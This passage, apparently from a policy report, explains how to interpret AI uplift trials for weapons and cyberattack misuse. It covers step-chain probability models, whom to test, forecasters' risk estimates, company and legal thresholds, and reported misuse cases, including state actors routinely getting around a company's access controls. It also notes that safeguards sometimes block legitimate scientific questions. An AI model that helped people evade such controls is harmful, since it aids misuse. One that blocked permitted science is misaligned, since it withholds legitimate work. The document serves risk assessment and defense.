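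Skill also matters when the model is available but wrong. In the earlier formula for success with the model, A = q + (1 − q) × c, q is the chance that the model is right and c is the chance that the user repairs a wrong answer, which depends on the user's skill. If the model is right 95% of the time, a fall in c from 60% to 20% lowers success only from 98% to 96%. If it is right half the time, the same fall lowers success from 80% to 60%. Better models therefore make retaining skill less important on average, but the remaining errors may be on the hardest problems, where users need more skill to notice them.

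The Trio result is worrying because the programmers with AI had learned least about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to make the loss larger, because even working out what to ask a chatbot makes people think about the task. None of these trials tested an agent that could do the whole job, so nobody knows yet how much larger the loss would be.

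## Judging what a result means for risk

A trial measures how much a model helps with one task, but an attack would need many tasks to go right, and somebody would have to attempt it. To judge what a trial result means for risk, an analyst has to estimate how the task fits into a whole attack, how many people might attempt one and how much harm a successful one would do. A company or government then has to decide how much extra risk is too much.

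### A chain of steps

Imagine a project with five steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance. The chance of finishing is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.1%

If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the chance of finishing becomes

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 5.6%

A trial of that one step would show a gain of 40 percentage points, but the chance of finishing the whole project would rise by only 2.5 points. A smaller improvement on every step can help more. Raising the chance of success on each of the five steps from 50% to 60% would raise the chance of finishing to 7.8%.

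These calculations assume that the steps are independent, so a person's success at one step doesn't help predict their success at the next. In practice, people who are good at one step are often good at others. Suppose half of those who try have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but about 29.5% of people finish, nearly all of them from the able half. If a model raises everyone's chance at one step to 90%, the able people gain nothing, and the others almost always fail at another step. The share who finish stays at about 29.5%, whereas the same improvement nearly doubled completions in the first calculation. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial seems closer to the second case, since its completions came from a few able people.

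The calculations are also based on only one attempt at each step. With three attempts at each, the chance of completing a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all five rises from 3.1% to 51%. How much time and money people have, and how quickly they notice a failure, can therefore matter more than their chance of getting a step right the first time.

An analyst should also include a trial's uncertainty when estimating how many people would complete a whole project. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a project that requires the core laboratory work from Hong and colleagues' trial and four other steps, each with a 50% chance of success. About four people would finish at the control group's rate of 6.6%, and about three at the model group's rate of 5.2%. But the trial's confidence interval also allows a gain of up to 6.9 percentage points, in which case about eight would finish.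 The trial is consistent with both a slight fall in completed projects and a doubling.

### How many people might try

The next step is to multiply by the number of people:

extra successes = people who try × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

If a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% among 1,000 novices who try, and from 10% to 20% among ten trained people who try, the expected number of extra successes is one in each group. A trial could not realistically detect the first effect, although it matters as much as the second if each success does the same harm. Trained people might do more harm per success, in which case the second effect would matter more.

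A model can also change how many people try. Suppose one in 1,000 novices succeeds without help. If another 1,000 novices try because the model exists, they would add one expected success even if it didn't help them. Uplift trials can't measure this effect, because researchers recruit and pay the participants.

### Novices or trained people

Researchers disagree about whether to test novices or experts. The argument for testing novices starts with how many of them there are. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a country of 300 million would contain about 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would contain 0.2 on average. For the two groups to pose the same risk, a biologist who wanted to cause mass harm would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice who wanted to.

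Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's trial of written plans, give two further reasons for excluding trained people. First, companies' safety policies mostly address whether a model gives a dangerous ability to people who lacked it, and trained people may already have it. Second, they say, including trained people would mix existing skill with help from the model and so inflate the measured effect. The first reason is sound when the aim is to apply those policies. The second is weak, because a control group of equally trained people would remove the effect of existing skill. In three of their four subject areas, Gupta and colleagues also exclude people with no technical education, arguing that such people couldn't act on a model's instructions.

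Those who would rather test trained people reply that intent to cause harm isn't spread evenly. Graduates led Aum Shinrikyo's biological program, and a senior US biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 US mail attacks. They also argue that trained people can use a new capability sooner, because they know what to ask and can recognize a good answer. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, a model may have been helping experts for a year or more.

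The chain of steps helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose a trained person has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing the fifth, while a novice has a 10% chance at each step. The table shows their chances of finishing all five.

| | Without the model | Model raises one 10% step to 50% | Model raises every 10% step to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained person | 6.6% | 33% | 33% |
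| Novice | 0.001% | 0.005% | 3.1% |

If the model fills only one gap, it multiplies both people's chances by five, but the trained person gains about 26 percentage points and the novice almost nothing. The two groups would add the same risk only if there were about 6,600 novices for every trained person. If the model fills every gap, that number falls to eight or nine. The case for testing novices therefore gets stronger as models become able to help with whole projects.

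Whether experts benefit first also depends on the task. They plausibly do on work at the limit of their ability, but on routine work, as in the customer support study, beginners gained most and experienced people gained little. A trial of experts doing something they already do well might therefore show no uplift even if AI would help beginners with the same task.

Experts are also harder to study. In the post for METR, the organizer points out that the laboratory trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Testing whether a model helps expert teams design something new would require recruiting those teams, deciding what counts as success when nobody has done the work before, and overseeing research that could itself be dangerous. The organizer wants researchers to start piloting such trials now so they have time to improve the methods.

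*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. About 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less skilled actors and states. But a state program with modest skills is very different from a novice working alone, and trials of novices provide little evidence about the risk from such a program.

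There is a good case for testing people between complete beginners and specialists, such as science graduates who have never worked in the relevant field. They far outnumber specialists and need less help from a model than beginners do.

### How forecasters connected the laboratory trial to risk

People have to estimate the numbers that a trial can't provide. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to do this for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues list them as 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were known, the 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete the three core tasks.

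| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual result, perhaps because people who have practiced a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, though, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

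The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Those who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They cut their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus by much more. Apparently most of them thought the outbreak risk depended largely on things other than what novices could do in a laboratory.

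Their answers to a hypothetical question suggest the same thing. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the model group succeeded and 5% of the control group did. With this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. If 50% of the model group succeeded, the median rose to 1.3%.

A simple model comes close to these answers. Suppose the risk has a fixed part, from accidents and skilled attackers, and a part that grows in proportion to novices' success with models:

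risk = 0.2% + 0.1% × uplift

This gives 0.3% with no uplift (a ratio of 1), 0.7% with fivefold uplift, and 1.2% with tenfold uplift, which is close to the forecasters' 1.3%. On this reading, they treated about a third of the risk as depending on what the trial measured. These are medians, so perhaps no single forecaster thought this way. Some may also have raised their estimates because a large uplift for novices would be a sign that models had become more useful to experts.

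The figures are still forecasts, not measurements. Nobody can check a 0.3% forecast against one year's events, and the forecasters agreed more closely in the second round partly because they had seen one another's answers. But the exercise does provide a record, made in advance, of how much a given result should change people's minds. Without one, people can easily decide after a worrying result that the trial never mattered much.

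### Thresholds in company policies and law

AI companies say in their policies when they think a model needs stronger safeguards. The main current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, has its own definition of catastrophic risk. The table compares their wording on biological and similar weapons.

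| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
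| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | An expert, or no human at all | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete all the engineering of a biological one unaided | Not stated |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
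| California | Anyone | "Expert-level assistance" that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Information the public can already get from other sources doesn't count |

Anthropic and OpenAI each set one threshold for people with basic training and another for experts or skilled teams, which covers both sides of the dispute about whom to test. Anthropic's second threshold applies when a model can replace someone a team could not do without, so it comes close to being a test of where the expertise lies. Anthropic (2026) revised that threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". Google defines people by their resources rather than their knowledge, so its definition would include a trained biologist with little money.

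The choice of comparison affects which trials are relevant. A control group with the internet and no AI roughly fits OpenAI's Tier 2 and Google's threshold. To test Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the control group should probably have models from 2023. Fixed comparisons like these avoid the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks only slightly better than the last. Google partly brings the problem back by also considering other companies' public models when it decides whether to release its own. If those models are as capable and less well protected, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. Each company's release may add little risk, but the total could still rise.

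None of the thresholds gives a success rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* critiques an earlier OpenAI policy that used the same wording for novices, and objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success from 1% to 3%, readers couldn't tell from OpenAI's wording whether that was "meaningful". Google's phrase "expected harm" is better in principle, because it combines the chance of success, the number of attempts and the damage. But estimating expected harm requires the numbers on which forecasters differed by a factor of 200.

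California's phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, not the difference it makes. The chemical plans in Amazon's trial showed that a model can give expert-level instruction without producing material uplift. Such a model might meet that part of the legal definition without meeting a company's uplift threshold. For computer attacks, the law instead covers an attack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so a novice who directs a model step by step would seem to fall outside that clause.

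SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds, follow the frameworks that contain them and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, but it doesn't set a test that a model must pass. Vague thresholds are therefore also hard to enforce, because it's unclear what would violate them. A year after the law passed, California is still working out how to implement it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

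### Turning a threshold into a test

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues proposed the Threshold Exceedance Criteria, a way to make such wording testable. Researchers first specify who counts as a non-expert, then which kinds of attack and which stages the plans must cover. Next they apply four tests to the model, and they conclude that it provides uplift only if it exceeds the limit on all four.

| Test | Limit | Areas where Amazon's model exceeded it |
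|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | A statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scoring scale | Radiological |
| Expert-level instruction | Specialists rate the instruction in at least 10% of plans as expert-level | All four |
| Interactive instruction | The model gives technical instructions for more than 70% of plans | All four |
| Reliability | Plans look more likely to succeed than past plots | Radiological, and chemical on one of two measures |

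The first test covers both generative uplift, the gain when people write a plan from scratch with the model, and revisionist uplift, the gain when they use it to improve an existing plan. The two can differ greatly, and in at least one area they were significant in opposite directions. In the radiological area, technical specialists gave plans written with the model from the start a 28% chance of delivering the weapon as intended, compared with 17% for plans that people revised with it. Specialists in how attackers operate gave the revised plans a 28% chance and the others 21%. Perhaps people who started alone kept the weak technical ideas in their first draft but used the second day to think harder about practical obstacles. The revised plans also took ten hours of work, compared with six for the others.

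Requiring uplift in both comparisons protects against chance results, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that was excellent at writing plans but useless at revising them would fall below the limit, even though anyone could ask it to write a plan.

The requirement of a 10% gain has a similar weakness. On a scale from 0 to 100%, it means ten percentage points, however low the starting point. A model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 6% would not meet the requirement, despite multiplying the risk by six. In biology, technical specialists gave the plans that people made with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the gain on this measure would have been only 2.6 points, though other measures, such as accuracy, could have shown a gain of ten.

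The reliability test compares the plans' chance of delivery with how often past plots led to someone using the weapon. That happened in about 55% of 387 known chemical plots but only three of 42 radiological plots (7%), and Gupta and colleagues used these rates as thresholds. The radiological plans, with a 23% chance of delivery, easily passed, but the same 23% would have fallen far short of the chemical threshold. The rule makes sense as a test of whether a model's users would do better than past attackers, but it doesn't identify the most dangerous plans, and a rate based on three cases is very uncertain. The test for interactive instruction is even less informative, because a conversation passes if a reply contains one instructional word, such as "procedure", and one technical word, such as "gram". About 96% to 98% of plans passed in every area.

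Specialists graded each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded. This method is worth copying because it lets an analyst multiply the chances of success at each stage of a single plan without assuming that the stages are independent. Multiplying each stage's average across many plans would require that assumption again, since strong plans tend to be strong at several stages.

The framework is useful mainly because a company has to choose its limits before it sees the results, and other people can then argue about those limits. The limits are still judgments about plans that nobody carried out.

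### Acting when a trial can't settle the question

A trial often leaves a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, the company concludes that there is uplift only if the evidence shows it. Under a more cautious rule, it would assume uplift unless the evidence rules it out. The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same trial. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success. The confidence interval in the Cambridge laboratory trial ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2, so the company would need safeguards under the second rule but not the first.

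The rules also create different incentives for a company that would rather not add safeguards. It benefits from a small trial under the first rule, because small trials seldom produce significant results, but has a reason to pay for a large one under the second.

OpenAI has leaned toward the cautious rule. When it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, it applied the safeguards for its High level of biological and chemical capability, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in computer attacks, having rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol only High. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

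The cautious rule also has drawbacks. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and a company that can never rule anything out will end up restricting every model. The organizer's post for METR suggests deciding separately when to start building safeguards and when they have to work reliably. Safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to find uplift will probably have to delay its model or release it with safeguards that haven't been properly tested. Building them early also gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless questions.

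### Evidence from real misuse

Real cases are less artificial than trials in some ways, because the people in them have their own goals and aren't limited to a few sessions. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support developing biological weapons. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic found and stopped these cases between December and August. Two involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable in order to study them.

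Anthropic concluded from the cases that state actors of concern were doing significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and were routinely getting around its access controls. It didn't take the cases as evidence that its models were about to enable a biological attack. At least two of the cases involved trained people, which gives some support to those who want trials with experts. But Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to tell what sophisticated users intend.

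Computer crime makes it easier to tell whether a model is more skilled than its user, because the finished software either runs or doesn't. For example, police might arrest someone for selling working malware, then learn from the chat logs that a model wrote it and that the seller couldn't fix even simple errors when the model was unavailable. This would be good evidence that the model supplied skill the seller lacked, because the loss of access would have accidentally tested what the seller could do without it.

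It still wouldn't prove uplift. If the seller could have bought similar software or hired a programmer, the model may have saved only money and time. To show that the model made the crime possible, investigators would need to know what the seller would have done without it, which they can rarely learn from a single case.

A collection of cases also cannot give a rate. If investigators find 20 people who relied on a model in this way, either 40 or 40,000 people may have tried. Companies see only what happens on their own services, and they miss users who hide their purpose well. An increase in reported cases could mean that models have become more helpful, that more people are using them, or that companies have become better at finding cases.

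A low success rate would also be less reassuring in computer crime than in biology. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of working on any one target, and the attacker can try 1,000 unrelated targets, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Each attempt may take almost no time or money, while a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks. OpenAI's thresholds reflect this difference. Its Tier 2 for computer attacks depends on whether a model removes the bottlenecks that stop small organizations from carrying out more attacks, and doesn't mention novices.

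Controlled trials supply part of what the cases lack. In RAND's cyberattack trial with 157 participants, the researchers knew how many people attempted the tasks, including those who failed, but not how many people outside the trial would try. Developers could help fill that gap by reviewing a random sample of conversations about computer security, as well as the ones their monitoring flags. The sample would miss rare cases and people who use other companies' models, but it would give a rough idea of how often novices attempt such work and how far they get.
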